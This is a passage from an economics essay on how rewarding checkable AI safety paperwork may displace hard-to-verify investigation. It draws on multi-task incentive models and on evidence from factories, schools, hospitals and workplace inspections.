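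A company that hires separate compliance staff to write the documents protects its researchers' time, but the researchers lose whatever they would have learned by writing. Delegation moves C₁₂ towards zero, whether it started positive or negative. This helps when the documents are mostly clerical but does harm when people think the problem through by writing them.

### Conviction, and whether rewards weaken it

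Rewarding documents can do harm only if someone would otherwise have done the other work. That is plausible at an AI company. Expert testers told OpenAI that its model felt slightly off, which was something no test covered. A company's leaders also have a selfish motive to look for unknown dangers, since an accident would drive away customers, though much of the damage might fall on people outside the company.

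Rewards might also weaken the conviction itself. Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, model a person who chooses how much of some good deed, a, to do. The person gains

(v_a + y·v_y)·a − C(a) + image

where v_a is how much the person cares about the deed, v_y is how much he or she cares about money, and y is the payment per unit. The image term is higher when observers think the person public-spirited and lower when they think the person greedy. Without payment, a large contribution is good evidence of a high v_a. With payment, observers learn only the sum v_a + y·v_y and cannot tell one motive from the other. If the two motives are uncorrelated, the weight that observers put on the deed as evidence of public spirit is

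1 / (1 + y²σ_y²/σ_a²)

where σ_y² and σ_a² measure how much people differ in their love of money and in their public spirit. If people differ equally in both, a payment of 1 halves the weight, and a payment of 2 cuts it to a fifth. The payment still has its ordinary attraction, so contributions can go up or down. They are most likely to fall among people who care a lot about their image.

Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson that fits this pattern. Of the women invited to become blood donors, 52% agreed without payment, 30% agreed for about $7, and 53% agreed when they could pass the money to a charity. Men's rates were 28%, 37% and 33%. To explain the difference between women and men, Bénabou and Tirole have to assume that women care more about appearing compassionate. They also warn against generalising, because there is plenty of evidence that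 ordinary incentives work in workplaces.

For safety researchers, the image effect applies only to the work that earns a bonus. A bonus for documents makes writing them less admirable. Investigating an odd result still earns no bonus, so a colleague who stays late to do it looks, if anything, more dedicated than before. On this theory, a bonus for exploratory research would be riskier, especially if it were small.

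A reward for one task can damage motivation for another if it changes what staff believe about their employer. In *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, Bénabou and Tirole (2003) study a principal who knows more than the agent about the task or the agent's ability. The agent may then take an offer of incentives as bad news about either, and the incentives work weakly in the short run and backfire in the long run. Their 2006 paper also mentions work by Florian Herold in which strong incentives signal distrust and so harm other parts of a job that has several tasks. Researchers who see their managers pay for complete files may conclude that the managers care about nothing else. This mechanism is the more worrying one, but it depends on what staff already believed. A company whose leaders visibly act on odd results could pay a bonus for paperwork without giving that impression.

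Bonuses can distort effort even when workers' conviction stays fixed. In Bénabou and Tirole's model in *Bonus Culture* (2016), a higher bonus for measured output reduces unmeasured effort. Firms competing for talented workers set bonuses too high, because the most productive workers gain most from a bonus and will otherwise go to a rival. Effort then shifts away from long-term investment, risk management and cooperation. AI companies compete hard for researchers, so the same could happen there. But they are more likely to reward research results or products than risk reports, and those bonuses would draw effort away from both checkable and hard-to-verify safety work.

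### Several principals at once

The contractor also had only one client, while an AI company answers to regulators in several jurisdictions, insurers, investors, large customers and outside raters. Bernheim and Whinston (1986) studied agents with more than one principal and noted the common complaint that government agencies pursue narrow mandates at the expense of other agencies' goals. This also happens inside firms, where a brand manager may report to both the marketing and the finance vice-president. The principals could gain by acting together.

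To see what happens when they do not, we can add a second checkable task to the earlier worked example, which makes task 3 the unmeasured one. Each pair of tasks has the same degree of substitution, 0.5, and the agent still likes the first few units of each task. One principal sees and rewards task 1, and another sees and rewards task 2.

| Reward for task 1 | Reward for task 2 | Effort on task 1 | Effort on task 2 | Effort on task 3 |
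|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The first principal pays 2 and gets six units. When the second principal does the same, the first gets only five, because the agent has shifted some effort to what the second is paying for. To get the sixth unit back, each has to pay 3, and the agent then abandons the unmeasured task. Neither principal wanted this or could see it happen. Even principals who all want the same thing may also each leave the slow, expensive checking to someone else.

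More principals can help in other circumstances. If regulators and insurers accept the same risk report, the company writes it once, and the second reward adds little work. If an insurer interviews engineers while a regulator reads documents, together they can learn more about the company than either could alone. *Incentives in Common Agency*, a theoretical paper on agents with several tasks and several principals, proposes a contingent monitoring scheme that leads the principals to coordinate, so that the agent treats the tasks as complements. The scheme works only if the agent's risk aversion falls fast enough as the agent grows richer, which is hard to establish for any company.

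### When AI writes the documents

AI tools can now draft much of this paperwork. Whether that leaves experts more or less time for investigation depends on how the reward responds to volume. In the first row of the earlier table, where k is 0.5 and the reward for documents is 4, the agent did 9.3 units of documents and only 1.3 of investigation. Suppose an AI tool doubles the number of documents that an hour of work produces. If the reviewer wants the same documents as before and gives no credit for more, the agent finishes them with half the effort and investigation rises to 3.7 units. If credit keeps rising with each document, the tool acts like a stronger incentive, because an hour of paperwork now earns 8 instead of 4, and investigation falls to zero.

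A law that fixes the contents of a report is closer to the first case, while a rating that ranks companies by the thoroughness of their disclosures is closer to the second. The first case can turn into the second, because a regulator who learns that reports have become easy to produce has less reason to keep them short.

Siddique describes another way the saving can disappear, this time inside the company. Managers see an AI tool draft a hazard analysis in minutes and shorten the schedule. The quality of the analysis drops, but the finished document looks the same, so they shorten the schedule again. Meanwhile, effort substitution occurs within the single task of analysis. The engineer could either check the draft or search for what it missed, but mostly checks the draft because checking has a clear end and produces visible progress. Siddique estimates that 60 to 70% of the effort goes to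 checking the draft.

The paper gives figures for four ways of working, assuming that an engineer alone finds 85% of hazards and an AI tool finds 65%.

| Way of working | Share of hazards found |
|---|---|
| Engineer reviews a draft written by AI | 68% |
| AI handles only formatting, templates and cross-references | 84% |
| Three engineers and the AI work separately, then combine results | 88% |
| Engineer works first, then asks the AI for gaps | 90% |

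In the first row, the engineer adds little to the AI's 65%. Siddique assumes that the draft limits the engineer to considering 80% of the possible hazards, that 30% of the effort goes to independent search, that the engineer keeps 70% of the findings the AI missed, and that the schedule has shrunk by 40%. Multiplying the remaining fractions (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6) leaves about a tenth of the engineer's ability to find what the AI overlooked. The values are illustrative, not measured, and multiplying them assumes that no problem makes another more or less severe.

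The conclusion also depends on how good the AI is. Siddique states that reviewing a draft does no harm once the AI alone finds 74% of hazards, but the paper's formula gives about 84%. The studies Siddique cites as evidence of the AI's weakness mostly tested older models. In one from 2023, 64% of the answers contained useful information, and in one from 2024, experts had to correct about half of ChatGPT's output. Current models are much stronger, and if a tool passed the threshold, drafting by AI would be an improvement even on Siddique's pessimistic assumptions.

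Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that as computing improves, the cost of carrying out any measurable task falls quickly, while the cost of verifying the result falls slowly because it depends on human time. They use the term "measurability gap" for the growing distance between what AI can do and what people can afford to check. When a task is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, companies profit by using the output unchecked and leaving the risk to others. They point out that the first popular AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds.

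Catalini and colleagues write about the whole economy, but their description fits a risk report well. An AI tool can write a plausible report cheaply, while an expert may need weeks to decide whether its reasoning is sound. Reviewers who receive ten times as many pages but have the same number of experts will be tempted to check only that the pages exist, without assessing the reasoning. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI for review, the obvious remedy, can create false confidence because the writing and reviewing systems may share blind spots. They also expect a shortage of future experts, since people acquire judgment partly by doing the routine work that AI is taking over.

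Human time may not always limit how much safety work can be checked. Wang and Huang name formal verification, in which a computer checks a proof, as a case where an evaluation could cover every dimension that matters. Work that can be expressed as such a proof will become easier to check as AI improves, but choosing which dangers to look for doesn't seem to be work of that kind.

### Formal models of AI regulation

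No published model appears to treat AI regulation as a multi-task problem in which only some safety work can be checked. Existing models of regulation treat safety as a single quantity. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that chooses levels of performance and safety for a general-purpose AI system, and a second company that adapts the system for a particular use. In this model, a weak minimum standard that falls mainly on the second company can make the final product less safe, because the developer does less safety work when it knows that the second company must reach the minimum anyway.

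*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a similar chain of companies, but in its model a minimum standard for the downstream firms never reduces the upstream provider's investment. The disagreement matters for regulators deciding which companies to regulate, but it is not relevant to multi-task distortion, because a company in either model cannot move effort from one kind of safety work to another.

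*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) treats an AI developer as Holmstrom and Milgrom's agent, but for tests of ability. Haupt and colleagues ask how the designer of a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, should weight the questions, given that developers will work to raise the score. With a single question, the answer is the one-task rule, B₁/(1 + rσ²C₁₁), so a question deserves less weight if its score is noisy or if it is costly for developers to improve on. Most benchmarks weight all questions equally. Using a family of small open models, the paper estimates that fine-tuning on worked examples is the cheapest way to improve on about half of the questions, while further pretraining, the expensive first stage of building a model, is cheapest for only 14%. Haupt and colleagues infer that equal weighting steers developers towards the questions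 where fine-tuning helps. This is a calculation of developers' incentives, and its measure of social value, which comes from workers' preferences, leaves out safety.

### When distortion should be large, small or reversed

These arguments give different predictions for different companies:

- Distortion should be large when the same few people write the documents, interpret the odd results and approve the launch. It should be larger still if credit grows with the volume of documents, if several outsiders each want their own, or if the demands arrive faster than the company can hire.
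- It should be small when separate staff can do the paperwork without much help, or when reviewers ask for a short, fixed list. It will also be small at a company that did almost no exploratory research to begin with, which is no comfort to anyone relying on that company.
- It should be reversed when the people who investigate also do the writing, before the decision, and later compare their predictions with what happened. A reward for documents could also increase investigation by persuading leaders to expand the safety budget by more than the documents consume.

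## Experiments that rewarded one task and measured another

The most direct test of these predictions would reward some AI companies for their documents, leave others unrewarded, and compare how much each group investigates. But there are perhaps a dozen companies to compare, which is too few to learn much from. Economists have run similar tests on factory workers, teachers and students. They rewarded some people but not others for one task, and compared how both groups did on a second, unrewarded task. Performance on the unrewarded task got worse in two of the best-known experiments, hardly changed in a third and improved in two others.

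### Speed and defects in Chinese factories

Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, studied 126 workers at five electronics and clock firms in Fujian, China. The workers packed GPS accessories and wall clocks, assembled alarms or fitted parts into clock modules. Managers counted what each worker produced, but they inspected at most 5% of the goods and kept no record of who had made a faulty one, so a careless worker ran little risk.

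Each session typically lasted three days. After a round under normal conditions, half the workers received a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, and the other half received a letter that only thanked them for their hard work. The groups then swapped. The target was hard for a worker of average speed to reach, and the bonus added about 40% to base pay. Hired inspectors secretly checked every unit and traced each defect to the worker who made it. The workers did not know they were in an experiment.

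The bonus raised hourly output by 16% compared with the thank-you letter. Defects also rose, from 1.2% of all the mistakes a worker could have made to 1.6%. That is an increase of about a third, but Hong and colleagues report 72% because they calculated it using logarithms. About a quarter of the hourly records contained no defects, and zero has no logarithm, so they added a tiny number to each record. This makes an hour with one defect instead of none count as an enormous increase. They report that the result holds under other adjustments and for the raw rate, but the simple difference between the two averages narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

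Nearly all the loss of quality came from the 64 workers who normally earned a fixed hourly wage. The bonus raised their output by 29%, and their defect rate rose from 2.4% to 3.2%. The other 62 already earned a piece rate. Their output rose by less than 4%, and their defect rate stayed at about 0.12%. In the published version of the paper, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) report a significant loss of quality only for workers on a fixed wage. They argue that piece-rate workers were already close to their maximum speed, so a further reward could have little effect.

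AI safety researchers mostly earn salaries, which would put them closer to the first group. But the factories, not the experimenters, decided which workers earned a piece rate, and the two groups did different jobs. Most of the piece-rate workers fitted parts into clock modules, a job in which mistakes may be rare under any kind of pay.

The thank-you letter raised output by about 9% over the first round, and Hong and colleagues found no rise in defects when they compared each worker's record with that worker's earlier one. They infer that workers could speed up without getting careless and that the bonus gave them a reason to cut corners. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because the bonus sped workers up much more than the letter did, and defects may increase only at the higher speed.

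Even so, the factories may have come out ahead. Output minus defects rose in every version of the analysis. For every 100 steps that workers on a fixed wage completed in an hour without the bonus, they completed roughly 129 with it and made about 4.1 mistakes instead of 2.4. Leaving aside the cost of the bonus, the employer gained unless one extra mistake cost more than about 17 extra steps were worth. A crooked label on a wall clock probably costs less than that, but a badly fitted circuit in a burglar alarm might cost more. The experiment showed that effort moved away from quality, but it did not measure the prices needed to tell whether this did harm.

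### One paid task out of two in the laboratory

Fehr and Schmidt (2004), in *Fairness and Incentives in a Multi-Task Principal-Agent Model*, built a laboratory version of the contractor's problem. At the University of Munich, 33 students played employers and 33 played employees for ten rounds, with a new anonymous partner each time. The employee chose an effort between 1 and 10 on each of two tasks. The employer's gross profit was

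10 × e₁ × e₂

so lopsided effort was worth little. The employee's cost depended only on the total, which makes the tasks perfect substitutes. The employer could offer a piece rate for task 1, or a fixed wage with the promise of a bonus that nobody could enforce.

| | Piece rate for task 1 | Promised bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Average effort on task 1 | 8.95 | about 6 |
| Average effort on task 2 | 2.75 | about 6 |
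| Average total effort | 11.70 | 12.05 |
| Employer's average profit, in tokens | 67 | 237 |

Total effort was almost the same under the two contracts, so the piece rate mainly changed where the effort went. In the last two rounds, employees on a piece rate did the minimum on task 2. Some employers had tried to prevent this by adding a generous base wage, hoping employees would put more effort into task 2 in return. A few did, but on average employers did not earn back the extra wage.

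This is the clearest demonstration of effort substitution among the five experiments, but the employers chose the contracts themselves. They offered the bonus in 267 of 330 cases, and those who preferred a piece rate may have differed in other ways. The bonus's success also depended on employers seeing exactly how much effort went into task 2, even though they could not prove it in court. Many paid less when effort on the two tasks was unequal. Exploratory risk research does not meet this condition, and an outside reviewer who cannot tell a careful search from a careless one has no basis for setting such a bonus.

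The experiment also did not test Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy, a fixed wage with no additional reward. Employers could have offered one by setting the piece rate at zero, but none did. In a companion experiment with a single task, by Fehr, Alexander Klein and Schmidt, contracts that offered only a generous fixed wage did very badly. The remedy relies on voluntary effort, and students choosing numbers in a laboratory have little reason to make any.

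### Teachers in Kenya and India

Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) evaluated a programme that a Dutch charity ran in western Kenya in 1998 and 1999. Fifty of 100 struggling schools, chosen at random, could win prizes for their teachers, such as a suit, a tea set or bed linen, worth between 21% and 43% of a month's salary. Prizes went to the schools whose pupils did best, or improved most, on the district's exams. Pupils who missed an exam were assigned a very low score, so that teachers would not gain by pushing weak pupils out.

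By the second year, the programme schools were 0.22 standard deviations ahead on the prize formula. A gain of 0.1 standard deviations moves a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 54th. About two-thirds of the lead arose because more of the enrolled pupils sat the exam. The dropout rate did not fall. Among pupils who took the district exams, scores were 0.14 standard deviations higher. The charity also set its own exam, which had no link to the prizes and, by the second year, consisted mostly of questions that were not multiple-choice. The programme had about zero effect on scores in that exam.

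The teachers' behaviour fits this pattern. Schools held more test-preparation sessions, and their pupils improved more on multiple-choice questions than on fill-in-the-blank questions. Teachers were still absent about a fifth of the time. Three-quarters of them told interviewers that they were assigning more homework because of the programme, but pupils reported no increase.

The Kenyan result fits George Baker's model better than it fits multi-task distortion. Glewwe and colleagues report that nothing the prizes ignored got measurably worse, and that the gap between the effects on the two exams is not statistically significant. Teachers found low-effort ways to raise the measure that taught children little, and they did so without giving up other work.

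A similar reward had a much better result in India. *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) describes an experiment in a representative sample of 300 rural government primary schools in Andhra Pradesh. In 100 schools, each teacher earned a bonus based on their own pupils' average improvement in mathematics and language. In another 100, the bonus depended on the whole school's improvement, and the last 100 had no bonus. The average bonus was about 3% of annual pay. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were 0.27 standard deviations ahead in mathematics and 0.17 ahead in language. They also did significantly better in science and social studies, for which teachers earned nothing extra.

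Half of the bonus schools, chosen by lottery, continued for five years. Muralidharan (2011), in *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay*, followed the children who spent all of primary school there. Where teachers had individual bonuses, the gains were:

| Subject | Did it earn a bonus? | Gain after five years, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Yes | 0.54 |
| Language | Yes | 0.35 |
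| Science | No | 0.52 |
| Social studies | No | 0.30 |

Children in schools with group bonuses did not score significantly higher than the comparison group after five years.

Glewwe and colleagues had suggested that exam technique might explain the early gains in unrewarded subjects, because some of the questions were multiple choice. Muralidharan's later results make this less likely, because the children also did better on questions they had to answer in their own words and on questions written to test understanding.

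Muralidharan and Sundararaman had reasons to expect little distortion. An earlier national survey had found a quarter of Indian primary teachers absent on any given day and fewer than half teaching. Teachers therefore had enough spare time to do more for mathematics without doing less for science. Attendance did not improve, but teachers taught more when they were present. One teacher usually taught a class every subject, so the habit of teaching more could easily spread to science, and a child who reads better can learn more from a science book. Muralidharan and Sundararaman also argued that good teaching and exam preparation differ less in India than elsewhere.

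The Indian result is much less reassuring for an AI company whose staff already work long hours on dangers that no rule covers, because they have no such slack.

### Whether workers expect anyone to notice

In *Carrots That Look Like Sticks*, Al‐Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2015) try to explain why workers on piece rates often don't neglect quality. In their experiments, people on a piece rate produced better work than people on a fixed wage, the opposite of the standard prediction. They argue that new workers don't know how well an employer can spot bad work. Paying by the piece would be foolish for an employer who couldn't spot it, so workers take the offer of a piece rate as a sign that the employer can, and they work more carefully.

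This account is compatible with the Chinese results. Regular employees already knew how rarely anyone checked their work, so they learned nothing new about inspection from a bonus. The account also suggests that AI staff under a new reporting duty may at first write carefully, because they assume the regulator can tell a good risk report from a bad one. If they then find that reviewers check only whether each section exists, they will gradually stop believing this and may take less care.

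Two further experiments, both described by Hong and colleagues, support the same conclusion. Tanjim Hossain and John List had earlier offered bonuses for quantity at one of the same Chinese factories, but in jobs where managers could observe quality. Quality did not fall. Raj Chetty, Emmanuel Saez and Laszlo Sandor paid academic referees to return their reports on time. The referees became much faster, and their recommendations to the journal's editor, who knew their names, were as good as before. Their comments to the papers' authors, who did not know their names, became slightly shorter.

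An AI safety researcher works under both conditions. Colleagues who understand the field can often tell whether an investigation was thorough, and their opinion may motivate the researcher to be thorough even when no outsider rewards it. This motivation is weaker in a small team where everyone is busy with the same deadline, or where confidentiality keeps most colleagues from seeing the work.

### The strength and length of the reward

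The two experiments in which unrewarded work suffered also had the strongest rewards and were the shortest. The factory bonus was worth about 40% of pay for a day or so, and the Munich piece rate usually covered the full cost of extra effort in a game that ended within the afternoon. The teachers' rewards were a few percent of annual pay and lasted for years. A stronger reward should displace more work, and a worker can neglect quality for a day without seeing the consequences, but we can't separate these effects because reward strength and duration varied together across the experiments.

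The strength of the incentive does not fully explain why Kenya and India differed, and who earned the reward may matter more. The Kenyan prizes came to roughly 2 to 4% of a year's salary for the teachers who won, close to the Indian average, although only about half of the schools won anything. But the Kenyan prizes depended on the average of a whole school, typically with 12 teachers. Glewwe and colleagues suggest that a weak, shared incentive encourages low-effort tricks, while a strong individual one can make lasting effort worthwhile. The Indian comparison between individual and group bonuses supports this in part, since the two did equally well in the first year and the individual bonus did better after that.

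The distortion did not always shrink with time. In Kenya, the narrow response grew in the second year, once teachers had seen the first prizes awarded and understood the formula. Companies will also learn what reviewers reward, so a study of the first year of a reporting duty could underestimate the distortion, or overestimate it if companies are still hiring the people they need.

Muralidharan cites experiments in New York and Tennessee where bonuses for teachers had no effect on test scores. A reward too weak or confusing to change the rewarded work is unlikely to draw effort away from other work.

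### From clocks and exams to safety judgment

Each of these experiments had to measure the unrewarded work. Inspectors could open a box and find the instruction sheet missing, and a charity could set a second exam. The factory managers could have done the same had they thought it worth the money. The experiments therefore concern work that is expensive to check, which is common in AI safety. One example is finding out whether testers got a model to show everything it can do. The experiments provide less evidence about work that nobody knows how to check, because even the experimenter could not tell which group had done better.

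The quality of some safety judgments may show only in a rare disaster. Suppose rewarding companies for their documents doubled each company's annual chance of a serious accident from 1% to 2%. Researchers would need about 2,300 company-years with the reward and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting this increase at the usual 5% significance level. Collecting that much data from twelve companies would take nearly 400 years.

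The harm is also hard to estimate when problems are rare. In the factories, the loss was a few more faulty goods a day, which a manager could weigh against the extra output. A month of investigation at an AI company will usually find nothing, so skipping it usually does no harm, but when there is a problem to find, the harm could outweigh the benefit of all the documents. The subjects of these experiments were also individuals who had to do both tasks themselves, whereas a company can hire help.

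Researchers could run an experiment closer to safety work by hiding a flaw in an AI model and asking several teams to assess the model. They would pay some teams for each finished document and others a flat fee, then count how many teams in each group noticed the flaw. A few weeks might be enough. The result would apply directly to the case of the team with the odd test answers, but not to dangers the experimenters hadn't thought of.

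## Targets, report cards and inspections outside AI

Governments and insurers have long judged organisations such as hospitals, schools and nursing homes on part of their work, and researchers have studied what happened to the rest. These organisations are more like a regulated AI developer than the individual workers studied in experiments are. However, the researchers rarely chose who would face the new rule and had to find a comparison group afterwards, which makes their evidence weaker.

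### Published scores in nursing homes and schools

In 2002 the US government began to publish quality scores for some aspects of nursing home care. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that the published measures then improved while unpublished ones got worse. Customers' choices became sensitive to the scores, which gave homes a commercial reason to raise them. Lu found no evidence that homes had cut the resources they put into quality. They seem to have divided about the same resources differently, which suggests distortion rather than underinvestment.

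Lu's *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?* found that non-profit homes were as responsive to disclosure as for-profit homes, improving on the disclosed measures and getting worse on the less disclosed ones. Some AI developers have a public mission in their founding documents, but this result gives little reason to think that a mission alone protects unmeasured work.

Some of the recorded gains in nursing homes may not be real. *Under pressure* (2019), a paper on how homes respond to ratings, describes false self-reporting as a strong possibility but offers no direct evidence of it.

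The Chicago public schools raised the stakes of their mathematics and reading tests in 1996–97. According to Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago*, the district put 71 elementary schools on academic probation that year, and teachers in those schools were soon extremely worried about their jobs. Jacob (2002), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, used individual pupils' records to compare scores with earlier trends and with other large Midwestern cities, and found that scores in both subjects rose sharply. But pupils made no comparable gains on a separate, low-stakes state exam.

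Jacob attributes the gains largely to skills specific to the rewarded test and to pupils trying harder. Teachers also spent less effort on science and social studies, which fits effort substitution. They taught skills that raised one test score and not another, which fits the misaligned measure in George Baker's model. And they placed more pupils in special education, which can remove weak pupils from a school's average without changing what anyone learns. In Andhra Pradesh, by contrast, teachers had spare time and science scores rose.

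Education Next warns that the city's pupils may have changed during those years, for example through immigration. That might explain a rise in scores, but it would not easily explain why scores rose on one exam and not the other.

### Bonuses for medical groups

*Can you get what you pay for?* (Mullen, Frank and Rosenthal, 2010) studied bonuses for medical groups in California that treated patients of the insurer PacifiCare. It compared them with PacifiCare's medical groups in Washington and Oregon, which earned no such bonuses, using data on care from 2000 to 2004. In 2002 PacifiCare announced bonuses for care such as cancer screening and blood-sugar tests. PacifiCare supplied only about 15% of the revenue the California groups received from fixed per-patient payments, and its bonuses had no clear effect on the measures they rewarded. In 2003 it joined five other insurers in a common scheme.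 Together the six supplied about 60% of that revenue, and the possible bonus for an average group was around ten times larger.

Cervical cancer screening rose by 3.5 percentage points relative to the Northwest in the first year of the larger scheme and by 6 points in the second. No other rewarded measure improved consistently. One measure of antibiotic prescribing, which earned a bonus only from PacifiCare, fell by about 3 points. Mullen and colleagues suggest that a small reward may not keep people from neglecting a task when a related task pays far more.

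California's insurers did not reward screening for chlamydia, a sexually transmitted infection, until 2004. Between 2001 and 2003 the average screening rate rose from 16.2% to 20.2% in California and from 11.6% to 22.8% in the Northwest. In 2004, with the reward in place, California's rate reached 27.6%, ahead of the Northwest's 25.7%. This looks like distortion, and a study of California alone could easily have missed it because the neglected screening was still increasing. Mullen and colleagues had expected the opposite, since a reminder system that calls women in for one kind of screening could also call them in for another. Apparently even the small cost of extending the system was too much when providers earned nothing for it.

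The rest of the evidence is weaker. The chlamydia comparison rests on 20 groups in the Northwest. Other unrewarded care, such as managing cholesterol drugs, hardly changed. In California, the use of asthma medication fell 8 points below its earlier trend even though it earned a bonus. But it also fell in the Northwest, and the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Mullen and colleagues conclude that the scheme produced neither a major improvement nor a notable disruption, and they acknowledge that they could not rule out harm to unmeasured care.

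### Falsified figures and neglected patients in England

England used much stronger pressure. From 2001 its health department gave an annual rating to each trust, the body that runs a group of hospitals or an ambulance service. About 50 kinds of target fed into the rating, but a few key ones, including waiting times, counted most. Managers who missed them could lose their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes large improvements in the reported figures. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. By March 2003 almost no English patient had a recorded wait of over 12 months for a non-emergency admission, compared with 10% of those waiting in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

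Some of these figures were false. Inspectors found evidence in a third of ambulance trusts that staff had "corrected" response times to bring them under the eight-minute target. A graph of these times shows a spike just before eight minutes and a gap just after. Nine hospital trusts had improperly altered their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. In some cases junior staff had followed a wrong procedure, while in others the misstatement appears to have been deliberate.

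Other trusts hit their targets by neglecting something else. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result, yet an audit of the hospital's new-patient figures might have found no errors. Some hospitals cancelled operations while officials were measuring emergency waits. Others left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, and those ambulances could not answer other calls.

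Bevan and Hood call both kinds of behaviour gaming, and estimate that between 7% and 33% of organisations engaged in it. But both ends of that range appear to come from studies of false figures. The 7% matches the deliberate misreporting found at three of 41 hospital trusts, and the 33% matches the altered times at a third of ambulance trusts. Nobody counted how many trusts had diverted effort from unmeasured care. The evidence for that diversion is a collection of cases, most of which were discovered by chance.

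They also point out that when a trust reports meeting its targets, the central authority can't tell which of four things has happened:

- the trust is doing well at everything;
- it is doing well at the measured work and badly at the rest;
- it has met the letter of the target and defeated its purpose;
- it has missed the target and hidden the fact.

A regulator who reads that an AI company has kept every commitment in its safety framework is in the same position.

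### Whether the English targets did harm on average

Cases like the eye hospital show serious harm, but not whether patients in general were better or worse off. Scotland provides a comparison because it shared England's health policy until 1999 and did not adopt the new regime. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, compared changes in the two countries between 1997–98 and 2003–04. The share of patients waiting over six months fell by 6 to 9 percentage points more in England than in Scotland, depending on the data source. The lower estimate is about 20% of the starting level. The corresponding figures are about 35% for waits over nine months and 60% for waits over a year.

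Scotland's official figures would have hidden much of this because they left out patients whom hospitals had classed as unavailable or of low clinical priority. These patients made up 28% of everyone waiting in December 2002. England's health budget and workforce also grew during these years. When Propper and colleagues allowed for spending and staff numbers, the estimated effect of the targets shrank but did not disappear.

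A second paper, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008), looked for harmful side effects. It found that, relative to Scotland, the average wait fell by 13 days and the 90th-percentile wait, which only a tenth of patients exceed, fell by 55 days. The shortest waits grew by about a day. English hospitals admitted 11% more non-emergency patients, with no drop in emergency admissions and no change in how long patients stayed. Some hospitals took people off the waiting list, temporarily or permanently. Death rates did not rise, and on some measures they fell.

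This is good evidence that the targets did not cause widespread neglect of hospital patients. The finding is compatible with what happened at the eye hospital, because Propper and colleagues drew their measures from admissions and deaths, and a patient who goes blind while waiting for a follow-up appointment may appear in neither.

Club Troppo's *When big brother knows best* (2018) quotes the summary of an economic study of the four-hour rule for emergency departments. The study found that affected patients waited 19 minutes less. Doctors gave more intensive treatment in the department and admitted more patients for costly hospital care, so the target distorted their medical decisions. Yet deaths fell by 14%, and the evidence suggests that the shorter waits were the reason. A target can therefore distort decisions and still save lives if what it measures is important enough.

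### Inspecting dangerous workplaces

The best evidence in favour of checking comes from California, where the state's safety regulator chose some workplaces for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales or firms' survival. Because selection was random, the result can't be due to careful firms attracting inspections or to dangerous firms improving anyway.

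Inspectors look for breaches of safety rules, but Levine and colleagues counted injuries whether or not a rule covered the cause. If employers had fixed what inspectors look for and neglected other common hazards, the extra injuries would have reduced the measured benefit. The 9% reduction in injuries is therefore closer to a net effect than any result in the studies of hospitals and schools. It shows that checking for known safeguards can reduce real harm, even if employers shifted some effort away from other hazards.

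A count of injuries over a few years would largely miss an illness that takes decades to develop or an explosion that happens at one plant in a thousand.

Inspections do not always have lasting effects. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (Chen and Dillender, 2025) found that US nursing homes respond strongly to their main quality inspection on several core aspects of care, but that nearly all of the responses drop immediately afterwards. The ratings still help to tell better homes from worse ones. The difference from California may arise because a guard bolted to a machine stays there after the inspector leaves, while a home has to provide good nursing every day. If so, an annual review of an AI company should have a more lasting effect on its installed controls than on how carefully its staff read ambiguous results.

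### What separated the good results from the bad

| Organisations | Checked work | Evidence of benefit | Evidence of displaced work |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nursing homes | Published aspects of care | Published scores rose | Unpublished scores fell |
| Chicago schools | Mathematics and reading tests | Scores rose sharply, but not on the state exam | Less effort on science and social studies |
| California medical groups | Screening, tests and some prescribing | Cervical screening up by 3.5 to 6 points | Chlamydia screening fell behind until it earned a bonus |
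| English hospitals | Waiting times | Average wait 13 days shorter | None on average, but severe harm in at least one hospital |
| California workplaces | Safety rules | 9% fewer injuries, 26% lower costs | None large enough to cancel the fall in injuries |

The quality of the measure seems to matter more than the pressure to meet it. Jobs were at risk in both Chicago and England, so strong pressure alone does not explain the pattern. A long wait itself harms the patient, and safety rules mostly concern things known to injure people. A higher score on one test is worth much less if pupils do no better on another.

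Capacity probably matters too. English hospitals had growing budgets and treated more patients, whereas a school day has a fixed length and the nursing homes apparently did not change how much they put into quality. This fits the earlier prediction that distortion is worst when total effort cannot grow. But five cases from different countries and industries are not enough to confirm it, and some of the studies checked for displaced work more thoroughly than others.

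### Harm that is too rare to count

Levine and colleagues could detect a 9% fall in workplace injuries because such injuries are common. By the standard used earlier for accidents at AI companies, detecting a fall that size takes roughly 1,800 injuries in each group, even if injuries are independent of one another. That is between four and five per workplace, which dangerous firms can reach within a few years.

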